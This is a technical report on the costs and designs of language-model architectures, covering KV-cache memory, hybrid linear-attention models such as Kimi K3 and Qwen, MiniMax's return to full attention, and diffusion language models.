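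Providers usually batch requests, decoding for many users at once. The chip then reads the weights once for the whole batch, but each request has its own cache, as *Exploring the Potential of Ultra-Low-Bit Inference on LLM Accelerators* (2026) points out. For the illustrative model, which has 60 GB of weights, the chip reads about 85 GB per generated token when serving one request of 100,000 tokens. With ten such requests, this falls to 31 GB per token, and no batch size can bring it below 25 GB, the size of one request's cache. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more generally that memory bandwidth limits attention during decoding at any batch size.

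The cache can be larger than the weights in real models too. *PackKV* (2025) gives the example of a 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama, which needs 50 GB of cache for a text of 100,000 tokens and only 14 GB for its weights.

### Agents and reinforcement learning

Agents have made long texts common because an agent calls a model repeatedly, and each call includes the transcript so far. If every turn adds 2,000 tokens, the transcript reaches 200,000 tokens after 100 turns, but the calls together contain about 10 million input tokens. *The Harness Effect* (2026) shows that the total input grows with the square of the number of turns.

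Providers avoid most of the repeated computation by keeping the KV cache between turns, and they charge much less for tokens already in it. In *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), a test in which agents search scanned financial records, Claude Opus 5.5 read 2.31 million cached tokens per attempt and wrote about 16,000, at an average cost of $1.56. Cached tokens made up 93% of its tokens but, at list prices, only about 30% of its cost. Gemini 4 Argon read 911,000 uncached tokens per attempt, which account for roughly three quarters of its $2.45 cost per attempt.

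Input's share of the bill depends on token prices. *The Harness Effect* reports about 100 input tokens for each output token and concludes that input makes up nearly the whole bill. But in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), which priced coding tasks at the rates for Kimi K3, output was at most 3.6% of the tokens and at least half of the cost. Whatever the prices, a long transcript makes each output token slower to generate, and the cache has to be stored between turns. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, describes how providers move the cache from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to cheaper kinds of memory.

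Reinforcement learning has made decoding part of the cost of training. In each training step, the model attempts every task in a batch several times. With 512 tasks, 16 attempts at each and 16,000 tokens per attempt, one step requires about 131 million generated tokens. The next step needs new tokens because the model has changed. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, cite studies in which generation took about 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time of a training step. They measured 49% for ordinary responses and 58% for long reasoning. In a *PEARL* (2026) experiment that trained an 8-billion-parameter model to fix software, generation took 81.8% of the time even though it used four times as many chips as the weight updates.

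Full attention explains only part of why generation is slow. *SortedRL* (2026) attributes slow generation mainly to limited memory bandwidth, but the chip uses that bandwidth to read weights as well as caches. *WAR* (2026) notes that the cache of one long attempt can grow to tens of gigabytes and force smaller batches. It also notes that the longest attempt in a batch can be tens of times longer than the median, which leaves many chips idle until it finishes. A more efficient attention layer would shorten the wait, but so would better scheduling.

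### Falling prices and rising bills

Inference, the use of a trained model, has become much cheaper for any given level of performance, but developers and customers have not spent less on it. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. They attribute a factor of about 3 to algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data. Over the same period, the price of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year because these models were larger and reasoned for longer. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending per run.

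Other estimates differ widely because they hold different things constant. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) tracked posted prices across the market and adjusted them for each model's capability. The adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, but did not fall in the last six months of that period. Zhu's data did not establish that the price per completed task fell. Epoch AI, a research institute, reports a 13-fold fall per year, but its estimate tracks the cheapest ways of completing a task rather than the whole market.

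| Price | Source | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| One model's posted price per token | Zhu | 7% lower |
| Posted price per token, adjusted for capability | Zhu | 40% lower |
| Lowest price of a given benchmark score | Gundlach and colleagues | 5–10 times lower |
| Lowest price of completing tasks | Epoch AI | 13 times lower |
| Running the best models on a benchmark | Gundlach and colleagues | 3–18 times higher |

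According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of the institute's findings, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, including training, in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* gives a reason to expect inference to remain expensive for the hardest tasks. These tasks need more steps, and the developer pays for those steps with every use, whereas it can spread the cost of training over all users.

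### Savings that leave the architecture alone

Developers can cut costs without changing the architecture, so high costs alone do not force a change. The simplest way is to store numbers in fewer bits. If the illustrative model used half a byte instead of two bytes for each number in its keys and values, its cache for a million tokens would shrink from 246 GB to about 61 GB. Replacing full attention in three quarters of the layers would save the same amount. Doing both would reduce the cache to about 15 GB, if the model tolerates the loss of precision.

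Software can also read less of the cache. Without changing any weights, Batista and colleagues restricted the remaining full-attention layers of several hybrid models to the first tokens, the most recent ones and a limited number of others that seem relevant to the current query. Average accuracy on 21 sets of long-text tasks stayed within half a percentage point of the original, and some models decoded up to 2.2 times faster at 256,000 tokens. The method doesn't save memory, because any part of the text may become relevant later, and it slows decoding on short texts.

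Gholipour and colleagues compare 80 methods of making generation more efficient in reinforcement learning. Some schedule the work better, and others avoid attempts the model would learn nothing from. In one widely used algorithm, the model learns from differences in score between attempts at the same task. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, there are no differences to learn from, so developers save money by filtering out such tasks.

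Developers can also train a smaller model for longer. Halving the parameters (N) and doubling the training tokens (D) leaves the training compute, 6ND, unchanged but halves the number of weights the chip must read during decoding. According to *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), frontier models train on up to 100 times as much data as would be best for training compute alone, to save on inference. Developers evidently care enough about inference costs to spend much more on training, and they can reduce those costs this way while still using a transformer.

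Better chips also help, but the trend in memory is mixed. Ma and Patterson report that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. The cost per gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose by about 35% between 2023 and 2025. Ordinary memory fell in cost by nearly half between 2022 and 2025, before all memory prices surged in 2026. More recently, Epoch AI found that the capacity of the world's chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

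High-bandwidth flash, one of the remedies Ma and Patterson propose, would offer ten times the capacity of HBM. Flash wears out when a chip writes to it too often, so it could store weights or a document collection that rarely changes, but not a cache that grows with every token. It would therefore relieve the pressure from large models more than the pressure from long conversations.

Most of these measures shrink the cache by a constant factor. A fourfold reduction lets developers process texts four times as long on the same hardware before they reach the same limit. Hybrid models also have this problem, since the illustrative model with 15 full-attention layers needs 246 GB at four million tokens. Memory use becomes independent of text length only if the design stops storing every earlier token.

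A model layer that performs fewer operations can still run more slowly. Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-2B on a chip designed for small devices and found that a linear-attention layer performed 8.7 times fewer operations than a full-attention layer on 4,096 tokens, yet took three times as long. The chip spent most of that time moving data. They reorganised the computation without changing the model, which made whole requests up to twice as fast across the models they tested. A new architecture's efficiency gains depend on software and chips that suit it, which is one obstacle to switching.

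### Where past efficiency gains came from

The switch to the transformer shows how much compute a new architecture can save. Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs, recurrent networks that read one token at a time and carry a memory of fixed size. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) credits the transformer with about a fifth of all algorithmic efficiency gains over nine years, measured on a logarithmic scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) argues that the transformer contributed much more for developers with a lot of compute.

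Researchers trained transformers and LSTMs with between 1.6 and 29 million parameters and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same prediction error. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as the transformer for a relatively easy target and 29 times as much for a harder one. Extrapolating from this trend, they estimate a factor of 77 at the scale of 2017, and a factor of 352 for an early form of the transformer at the scale of 2023.

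The factor grows because the two architectures improve at different rates. The prediction error L of each falls with training compute C approximately as

L = L₀ + A·C^(−α),

where L₀ is the error that no amount of training removes, and A and α depend on the architecture. If α is smaller for the LSTM than for the transformer, the compute that a developer saves by switching grows in proportion to C^(1 − α_LSTM/α_transformer). With an invented ratio of 0.8 between the exponents, 100 times as much compute makes the saving 2.5 times as large. If the exponents are equal, the saving is the same at every scale.

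Gundlach and colleagues found nearly equal scaling exponents for a modern transformer and one without four later improvements. The smaller changes they tested, such as new activation functions and ways of encoding position, improved efficiency by less than a factor of ten in total. In their reconstruction, algorithms became 3,360 times more efficient by 2023, and the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. They infer that large future gains may also depend on fundamentally new architectures.

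The figure of 352 is much less certain than 7.9 and 29. It comes from extending a trend from tiny models to training runs of about 10²² operations, and over that range small errors in the exponents produce large errors in the result. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that researchers know far less about scaling LSTMs than about scaling transformers, so better settings might narrow the gap. They tested a plain one-layer LSTM and no later recurrent designs, so their results do not show how Mamba would compare.

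Other evidence suggests that data has contributed more to efficiency than model design. Patel and Han trained models using different combinations of designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, newer data reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, and newer designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. All the designs were transformers, so neither gain required a different architecture.

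Patel and Han did not test the switch from LSTMs, so their result doesn't rule out a large gain from it. Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on data but estimated from earlier research that it contributed a factor of at most 3. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter more for small models such as theirs, and that the main benefit of design changes may have been to make very large training runs possible.

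Developers may have trouble recognising a successor to the transformer if its gains also depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such a design could perform worse than the transformer in small experiments and better in large ones. A company would therefore reject it unless it risked a great deal of compute on large experiments.

### Capability per dollar

An LSTM's memory does not grow with the text, so it has a clear advantage in decoding long texts. Developers still moved to the transformer, whose cache does grow, because it gave them much more capability for the same training budget. They select for capability per dollar, which depends only partly on efficiency.

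Suppose an agent with full attention costs $1.00 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, while one with a cheaper architecture costs $0.70 and succeeds 50% of the time. On average, a completed task costs $1.25 with the first agent and $1.40 with the second, and the user also has more failures to find with the second.

Customers may care even more about a model's success rate when the alternative is human labour. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as people on tasks that the models complete half the time. If a person charges $100 for such a task and the model costs $3 per attempt, halving the model's cost saves $1.50 per attempt, while raising its success rate from 50% to 60% saves about $10 in labour.

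When a provider has more customers than its chips can serve, saving memory also lets it serve more of them. If a new design halves the memory that each long conversation needs, the memory left after loading the weights can hold about twice as many of these conversations. Serving the extra customers is worth far more to the provider than the lower cost of any single conversation, as long as the model still does what customers pay for.

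## How far have the designs of leading models already changed?

Developers have already changed nearly every part of the 2017 transformer, mostly to reduce the computing resources that long texts and large models require. Tan and colleagues traced these changes through 59 releases from 14 model families between October 2022 and September 2026, and could classify the attention layers of 58. All six releases from 2022 and 2023 use a single kind of attention throughout, while 17 of 27 releases from 2026 combine at least two kinds of layer. Developers have not settled on one replacement for full attention, and some have undone earlier changes.

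### Shrinking the cache

In the 2017 design, every attention head computes and stores its own keys and values. With this design, the illustrative model from the cost calculations, which has 64 heads in each of its 60 layers, would need almost two terabytes of KV cache for a million-token text. In 2019 Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, proposed that all the heads in a layer share one set of keys and values but keep their own queries. This cuts the model's cache by a factor of 64, but every head then has to search the same keys. Grouped-query attention, a compromise from 2023, gives each group of heads its own keys and values. It remains common, and several releases from 2026 use it in every layer.

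DeepSeek used a different method in 2024, called multi-head latent attention (MLA). For each token, a layer stores one compressed vector, from which it can reconstruct separate keys and values for every head.

Sliding-window attention lets each token attend only to the most recent few hundred or few thousand tokens. Information can still travel further, because the oldest tokens in the window already carry information from tokens before them, gathered in earlier layers. With a window of w tokens, information can travel about l × w tokens in l layers, though it mixes with other information at every layer. *GatedFWA* (2025) describes early versions of such fixed patterns, including the Sparse Transformer (2019) and the Longformer (2020), and calls sliding windows an industry standard.

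Learned sparse attention chooses tokens by their content instead of their position. In DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which DeepSeek used in its V3.2 model of December 2025, a small indexer scores the relevance of every earlier token using little compute. The main attention then reads only the tokens with the highest scores, so if the indexer gives an important token a low score, the main attention does not read it. The cache stays as large as before, and the indexer still has to score the whole text. To save work, five of the 27 releases from 2026 reuse one layer's selections or stored entries in later layers.

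The table applies these changes to the illustrative model. The window size, the vector length and the number of selected tokens are assumptions.

| Attention in the illustrative model | KV cache for a million tokens | Cache read per new token |
|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and values for all 64 heads | 1,966 GB | 1,966 GB |
| Eight shared sets | 246 GB | 246 GB |
| One shared set | 31 GB | 31 GB |
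| One compressed vector of 512 numbers per layer | 61 GB | 61 GB |
| Eight shared sets, with windows of 1,024 tokens in 50 layers | 41 GB | 41 GB |
| Eight shared sets, with 2,048 selected tokens per query | 246 GB, plus the index | 0.5 GB, plus the index |

DeepSeek has combined several of these measures. Its V4 model of June 2026 stores distant text in compressed entries and keeps finer detail for recent tokens. None of the DeepSeek releases that Tan and colleagues list uses linear attention, so a leading developer has kept cutting costs with attention alone.

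### Mixture of experts

Most of a large model's weights are in the feed-forward parts. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one large feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts. A router, a small learned matrix, scores the experts for each token. The layer runs only the experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by score.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 896 experts in a layer and uses 16 of them for each token, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*. Only about 3.7% of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active at a time. Using only some of the experts reduces arithmetic but not memory use, since all the weights have to be loaded. At half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes.

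The saving in memory traffic depends on the batch size. If tokens chose their experts at random, a batch of 100 tokens would use about 84% of the experts in a layer, so the chip would have to read most of the weights, though that reading would be shared across the 100 tokens. The experts process each token separately, so the attention layers still move information between tokens, as in the original transformer.

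### Linear attention

Linear attention removes the growing cache. In full attention, the softmax applies an exponential to the dot product of each query and key, so the layer needs every key again whenever a new query arrives. Without the exponential, the weight of an earlier value vᵢ is simply kᵢᵀq, and one can regroup the sum:

Σ vᵢ(kᵢᵀq) = (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ)q

The bracket on the right does not contain the query. The layer can therefore keep it as a running matrix S, add to it at every token, and read from it by multiplying it with the current query:

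S_t = S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ, with output o_t = S_t q_t

The product v_t k_tᵀ is a matrix whose entries are each number of the value multiplied by each number of the key. If keys and values have 128 numbers each, S has 16,384 numbers, however long the text is. According to Zhang and colleagues, a linear layer's memory in Qwen3.5-2B takes up 1 MiB, and a full-attention layer's cache reaches that size after 512 tokens. The fixed memory is therefore smaller only for texts longer than that.

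Updating S one token at a time would make training slow, a problem earlier recurrent networks had. Current software divides a text into chunks, does most of the computation for all chunks in parallel, and passes only the matrix S from one chunk to the next.

A small example shows what the layer gives up. Suppose that keys have two numbers and values only one, so that S has a single row. The layer stores the value 10 under the key (1, 0) and the value 20 under a similar key, (0.8, 0.6). Both keys have length 1, and their dot product is 0.8. The memory becomes

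10 × (1, 0) + 20 × (0.8, 0.6) = (26, 12).

A query equal to the first key now returns 26 instead of 10, because the result also includes 0.8 × 20 from the other entry. A query equal to the second key returns 28 instead of 20.

Full attention can separate the two entries. If the query is 20 times the first key, the scores are 20 and 16 (without the division by √d). The softmax turns these into weights of 0.982 and 0.018, and the output is 10.2. Making the query longer moves the weights even closer to 1 and 0, whereas in linear attention it only scales the same mixture.

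### The gated delta rule

Later designs changed how the layer updates S. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, write the main ones in a common notation. Lightning attention multiplies the old matrix by a fixed number below 1 at every step, so that old entries fade. In Mamba-2, a newer version of Mamba, the rate of fading depends on the current token. Gated DeltaNet also corrects old entries:

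S_t = α_t S_(t−1)(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

Here α_t is the decay, β_t is the strength of the update, and I is the identity matrix. Both α_t and β_t lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the current token. With α_t and β_t at their upper limit of 1, the formula simplifies to

S_t = S_(t−1) + (v_t − S_(t−1)k_t)k_tᵀ.

The layer computes what the memory currently returns for the new key and writes only the difference. This is the delta rule.

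In the example, the memory is (10, 0) after the first entry and returns 8 for the key (0.8, 0.6). The layer adds the missing 12 under that key, and the memory becomes (10, 0) + 12 × (0.8, 0.6) = (19.6, 7.2). The second key now returns exactly 20, but the first returns 19.6.

| Layer | Result for the first key (correct value 10) | Result for the second key (correct value 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 26 | 28 |
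| Delta rule, α = β = 1 | 19.6 | 20 |
| Full attention, queries 20 times the keys | 10.2 | 19.8 |

The delta rule thus favours new entries over similar old ones. This helps when a variable in the text changes its value or a character moves to another town, but not when both entries are still correct.

Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), the version in Kimi K3, replaces the single decay α_t with a separate one for each number in the key. When all these decays are equal, KDA becomes Gated DeltaNet, according to *KDA Attention*, a documentation page for the Frankenstein Transformer software library. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) uses the update rule to show that information in a KDA memory can fade at several rates at once. A layer can therefore keep some information for a long time while discarding other information quickly.

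### Limits on recall and copying

In the example, the matrix (10, 20) would return both values correctly, although the delta rule did not find it in one pass through the text. If the text also stored the value 5 under the key (0, 1), no matrix of this size could return all three values. In general, a matrix whose keys have d numbers can guarantee exact recall of at most d arbitrary key-value pairs. If the keys are random and the layer simply adds its entries, n other entries produce an error of roughly √(n/d) times the size of a value. With 128 numbers per key, the error is as large as the value after about 128 entries.

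Every fixed-size memory has a more general limit, whatever its update rule. A memory of b bits has at most 2ᵇ states. When there are more possible texts than states, at least two texts leave the memory in the same state, and a model that relies on it cannot copy both correctly. A random token from a vocabulary of 131,072 contains 17 bits, so a 1 MiB memory can hold at most about 490,000 such tokens. Interference begins far earlier, as the calculation for random keys indicates. A KV cache has neither limit because it gains an entry with every token.

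Most text is much more predictable than random tokens, so poor recall may hardly affect a model's average prediction error. According to Tan and colleagues, *Zoology*, a study of recall, found that models with similar average quality can differ greatly in their ability to retrieve a paired item. A developer who compares architectures by prediction error alone may therefore miss the main weakness of a fixed-size memory.

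There are also simpler ways to limit memory than linear attention. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of modifying trained transformers. In the first, researchers had replaced a transformer's full attention with linear attention and retrained the model. In the second, the original transformer was given a sliding window without any retraining. In the basic setting, each token could attend to only the first four tokens of the text and the 60 most recent. The first four matter because transformers learn to put surplus attention on them, and performance collapses when later tokens can't attend to them.

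The windowed transformers had the best average score for 9 of 11 original models. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, they kept 93.2% of the original score on average, while the best linear method kept 92.4%. The comparison for QwQ-32B looks wrong, because the windowed and original versions have identical scores on all six tests. This happens with no other model and suggests that the window was not active.

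Such exams depend mostly on knowledge stored in the weights, so a short window does little harm. It does far more harm when a model has to write out a solution. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score fell from 75.6% to zero with the 64-token window. It scored 41.7% with a 512-token window, and the model's best linear version scored 29.6%.

Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues also hid a piece of information in texts of about 4,000 tokens and asked models to find it, in three variants of the test. Llama-3.1-8B with a 128-token window found it in 9% to 17% of cases, and LoLCATs, a linear method that also uses a small window, found it in 0% to 4%. The result is evidence against converting models to linear attention with little compute, but it is weak evidence about models that developers train with linear attention from the start. It is even weaker evidence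 about hybrids, because the researchers left out every model that keeps full attention in some layers.

### What the cheaper layers do in a hybrid

Qiao and colleagues trained small hybrids from scratch, with full attention in every second layer. The other layers used either sliding windows or one of three fixed-size memories (Lightning attention, Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet). This choice made almost no difference to ordinary prediction error. The hybrids differed considerably in how well they predicted words that depend on distant text, but mostly early in training. With more training, they approached the level of a model with full attention in every layer.

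Qiao and colleagues tested which layers carried the distant information by restricting one kind of layer at a time to roughly the last 2,048 tokens. Restricting full attention sharply increased the error on long texts in every hybrid, while restricting the other layers had little effect. They also trained simple classifiers to identify a hidden item from the internal values after each layer. In the middle of the network, the classifiers improved almost only after full-attention layers. Even Gated DeltaNet, whose memory can in principle reach back to the start of the text, contributed little.

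Making the efficient layers more capable can delay when the full-attention layers learn to retrieve. Hybrids with windows of 2,048 tokens learned it later than those with windows of 128, an effect Qiao and colleagues call "Large-Window Laziness". A large window already contains most of what the model needs to predict the next token, so training puts less pressure on the full-attention layers to search further back.

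The largest of these models had 0.66 billion parameters, and the experiment that restricted the layers used models of about 0.2 billion. Half of their layers used full attention, a larger share than in most commercial hybrids. A model with fewer full-attention layers might rely more on its fixed-size memories.

### Which leading models are hybrids?

Tan and colleagues count any mixture of two kinds of attention or memory as a hybrid, including sliding windows combined with full attention. In their list, linear-attention or state-space layers appear in none of the six releases from 2022 and 2023, 6 of the 25 from 2024 and 2025, and 9 of the 27 from 2026. Six of those nine belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. These figures show that linear attention has spread less widely than the count of all hybrids suggests. They are not market shares, because Tan and colleagues work at Alibaba and selected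 the releases themselves.

The ratios below for gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-27B come from Batista and colleagues. The ratio for Kimi K3 follows from the layer counts on Moonshot AI's model card. All the others come from Tan and colleagues.

| Model | Year | Cheaper layers | Cheaper layers for each full-attention layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-01 | 2025 | Lightning attention | 7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2025 | Sliding windows | 1 (18 of 36 layers are full) |
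| Qwen3-Next | 2025 | Gated DeltaNet | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2026 | Gated DeltaNet | 3 (16 of 64 layers are full) |
| Gemma 4 | 2026 | Sliding windows | 4 or 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | KDA | 2.9 (24 of 93 layers are full) |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 2026 | Gated DeltaNet | 3 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 2026 | Sliding windows | 6 (10 of 70 layers are full) |

Nvidia's Nemotron 3 combines Mamba (state-space) layers, full-attention layers and feed-forward-only layers. In nearly all hybrid models like this, the developers fixed the pattern of layers before training. A few research models instead mix attention and state-space components within a layer. Hymba, for example, runs attention heads and state-space heads side by side.

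*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Moonshot AI, gives the most direct published comparison with full attention. It presents a hybrid of KDA and MLA with 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. The hybrid scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The same design with Gated DeltaNet in place of KDA scored 47.9, and a full-attention model, with MLA in every layer, scored 47.2. The hybrid needs up to 75% less cache, and Moonshot AI's project page reports that it generates tokens 6.3 times as fast as the full-attention model at a context length of a million tokens. Reading a quarter of the cache would explain at most a fourfold speedup. The freed memory also allows larger batches, which could account for the rest.

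If these results hold generally, developers can adopt a hybrid for efficiency without losing capability. But Moonshot AI tested its own design, and MMLU-Pro uses short texts. The gap between KDA and Gated DeltaNet also seems to conflict with Qiao and colleagues' finding that which efficient layer a hybrid uses hardly matters after enough training. The two studies used very different model sizes and measures, so both findings could be right.

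Moonshot AI then used the same hybrid design for its largest model, Kimi K3. The launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), lists KDA as one of the model's two main architectural changes. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports the company's claim that training was about 2.5 times as efficient as for its predecessor. That figure reflects the combined effect of the new layers, a sparser mixture of experts, better training methods and better data, so it doesn't show how much the hybrid design contributed.

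The remaining full-attention layers have since come under the same pressure. They still take up most of the decoding time for long texts, according to Batista and colleagues. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. This model replaces full attention with learned sparse attention in all 24 of those layers and keeps the 69 KDA layers (Raschka, 2026, *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*). Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GLM-5.3-Flash, both from August 2026, also combine linear attention with sparse attention. No layer in these models uses full attention, although the sparse layers can still select from any part of the text.

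### MiniMax's return to full attention

The Chinese developer MiniMax adopted linear attention early and then gave it up. Its MiniMax-01 and M1 models of 2025 had seven linear-attention ("Lightning") layers for each full-attention layer, but their successor, M2, has full attention in every layer. MiniMax said at the time that its hybrids had matched full attention on standard benchmarks but showed weaknesses in multi-step reasoning at larger scale. It also said that the software for linear attention was not mature enough to deliver the expected savings.

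Both reasons fit other evidence. Zhang and colleagues found that linear layers ran more slowly than full attention on a chip for small devices, despite needing far fewer operations. Agents add a further difficulty. Software can cut a KV cache off at any token and continue from there, which is useful when several requests begin with the same text. It cannot remove the most recent tokens from a linear layer's running matrix, so it has to save copies of the matrix along the way.

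MiniMax soon moved away from full attention with its M3 model of June 2026, which has 3 full-attention layers and 57 that read only selected blocks of tokens. The company therefore still wanted attention that takes less compute, but chose a kind that keeps every token in the cache. Its return to full attention is evidence against linear attention more than against efficiency pressure. Qwen and Kimi moved toward linear attention over the same period, so the weaknesses MiniMax found may be specific to Lightning attention, which fades old entries at a fixed rate and has no delta rule. No published experiment isolates the effect of these differences at the scale of these models.

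Full attention remains competitive in K2-Horizon, an open-weight model from September 2026 with 375 billion parameters, which uses grouped-query attention in every layer. *K2-Horizon* (2026), its developers' report, ranks the model first or second among open-weight models on most agentic and coding tests, although it activates fewer parameters than all but one of the models compared. It did worse on difficult scientific questions. The result shows that a model can perform well on agentic tasks without a hybrid design, but not that full attention is better, since K2-Horizon's data and training also differ from those of its rivals.

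### The undisclosed designs

Almost all of this evidence comes from open-weight models, many of them Chinese. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about the layers of their most capable systems. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4, which are open-weight, both mix sliding windows with full attention, so these two companies have at least trained such models. But their closed models may differ, since a company may release an open model because it contains nothing that competitors don't already know. Outsiders also can't infer the design from low prices or long context limits, because sparse attention, compressed caches and linear attention can all make these possible.

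Tan and colleagues compared 11 of the strongest open-weight models as of 22 September 2026. Five contain linear-attention layers, one (K2-Horizon) uses full attention throughout, and the other five rely on sliding windows, compression or sparse attention. All 11 store entries for earlier text and can search them when processing later tokens. It is unknown whether the best closed models do the same.

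### Is a hybrid still a transformer?

Judged by the number of parts changed, Kimi K3 is already far from the 2017 design. It uses linear attention instead of full attention in 69 of its 93 layers, and experts instead of a single feed-forward network in all but one. Its "attention residuals" let each layer draw more on some earlier layers than on others, instead of adding up all layers' results equally. It also has no position encoding, which explicitly marks the position of tokens, and Raschka knows of no earlier frontier model that omits it. Kimi K3 can probably manage without it because its linear layers update their memory in order. Qiao and colleagues found that removing position encoding from the full-attention layers of a small hybrid model improved its handling of long texts.

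How a model retrieves information from distant text is a better guide to which mechanisms a successor will share. A transformer keeps a list of entries that grows with the text, and searches it by comparing queries with keys. Current hybrids still keep such a list, so by this criterion they are modified transformers. In Qiao and colleagues' experiments, long-range retrieval depended on that list, much as Zamba2-7B's exam score depended on a few attention heads.

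K3.1 Pro passes the same test because its sparse layers search a stored list, even though they read only part of it. A model made entirely of Mamba or Gated DeltaNet layers would fail, but none of the 11 leading open-weight models is built that way.

The criterion covers only retrieval over long distances. In a model like Kimi K3, about three quarters of the layers that move information between tokens use a running matrix to do it. Mamba can perform induction without attention, so the linear layers of a hybrid could do much of the copying from nearby text. A hybrid might use the same kind of attention head as an older transformer to find a name from 100,000 tokens earlier, but a different procedure to repeat a name from the previous sentence.

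## Which designs would be a real break, and what stands in their way?

Hybrids store earlier text in a new way, but like other language models, they write one token at a time, send each token once through a fixed stack of layers, and keep the same weights while they run. Researchers have built models that change each of these features, as well as models that predict something other than text. Whether any of them spreads depends on how well it works at large scale and on how much developers have already invested in the current design.

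### Diffusion language models

Most language models are autoregressive, which means that they produce each token from the ones before it. A diffusion language model starts with a block of placeholders and replaces many of them in each pass. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLaDA MoE v2*, use the most common variety, masked diffusion. During training, software picks a noise level t between 0 and 1 and hides each token of a text with probability t. A transformer then predicts the hidden tokens. It has no mask over later tokens, so it can use the text on both sides of a gap. Training minimises

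L = −E[(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | x_t)],

where x_t is the text with its gaps, the sum runs over the hidden tokens xᵢ, and E is the average over texts and noise levels. The software hides a share t of the tokens on average, so dividing by t keeps texts with many gaps from dominating the result.

The model generates text by filling in a block of tokens over several passes. The models in *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) use blocks of 32 tokens. In each pass, they fix every token with a probability above 95%, or a set number of the most probable tokens if too few reach that level. They generate the blocks in order from left to right, so the software can keep finished blocks in a KV cache.

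This makes better use of a chip that serves one user. The illustrative model from the cost calculations has 60 GB of weights, which the illustrative chip reads in 6 milliseconds. An autoregressive version therefore generates at most about 167 tokens per second for one user. A diffusion version might generate 256 tokens in 16 passes. Each pass takes about 15 milliseconds, because the chip has to do the arithmetic for all 256 positions, so the model generates about 1,040 tokens per second.

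The advantage disappears on a busy server. With 256 users, the autoregressive version also needs about 15 milliseconds per pass, but each pass produces 256 finished tokens, for a total of about 16,700 per second. The diffusion version stays at 1,040 tokens per second because a single user already keeps the arithmetic units busy. Ignoring caches, the autoregressive version has the higher total output with more than about six users.

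Measured crossover points vary around that number. *How Efficient Are Diffusion Language Models?* (2025) reports that block diffusion was ahead only in batches of up to two or four requests, depending on prompt length. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) puts the crossover with Google's autoregressive Gemma 4 at around 32 simultaneous requests, although nobody had yet tuned the diffusion model for larger batches. Very long texts could raise the crossover further, because each user's cache then limits how many requests fit into a batch, and a diffusion model reads that cache once for a whole block of tokens.

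Google released DiffusionGemma, an experimental open model with 26 billion parameters, in June 2026. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, report that it generates text up to four times as fast on a dedicated chip, but that its output is worse than Gemma 4's and it can cost more to run in a busy data centre. Cost pressure therefore currently favours diffusion mainly on personal computers and in products whose users will pay for speed.

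LLaDA2.0-flash, the largest diffusion model with a published size, has 100 billion parameters. Bie and colleagues made it by retraining an autoregressive model. It averaged 73.2 over a broad set of benchmarks, compared with 72.2 for the instruction-tuned version of that autoregressive model and 73.6 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has less than a third as many parameters.

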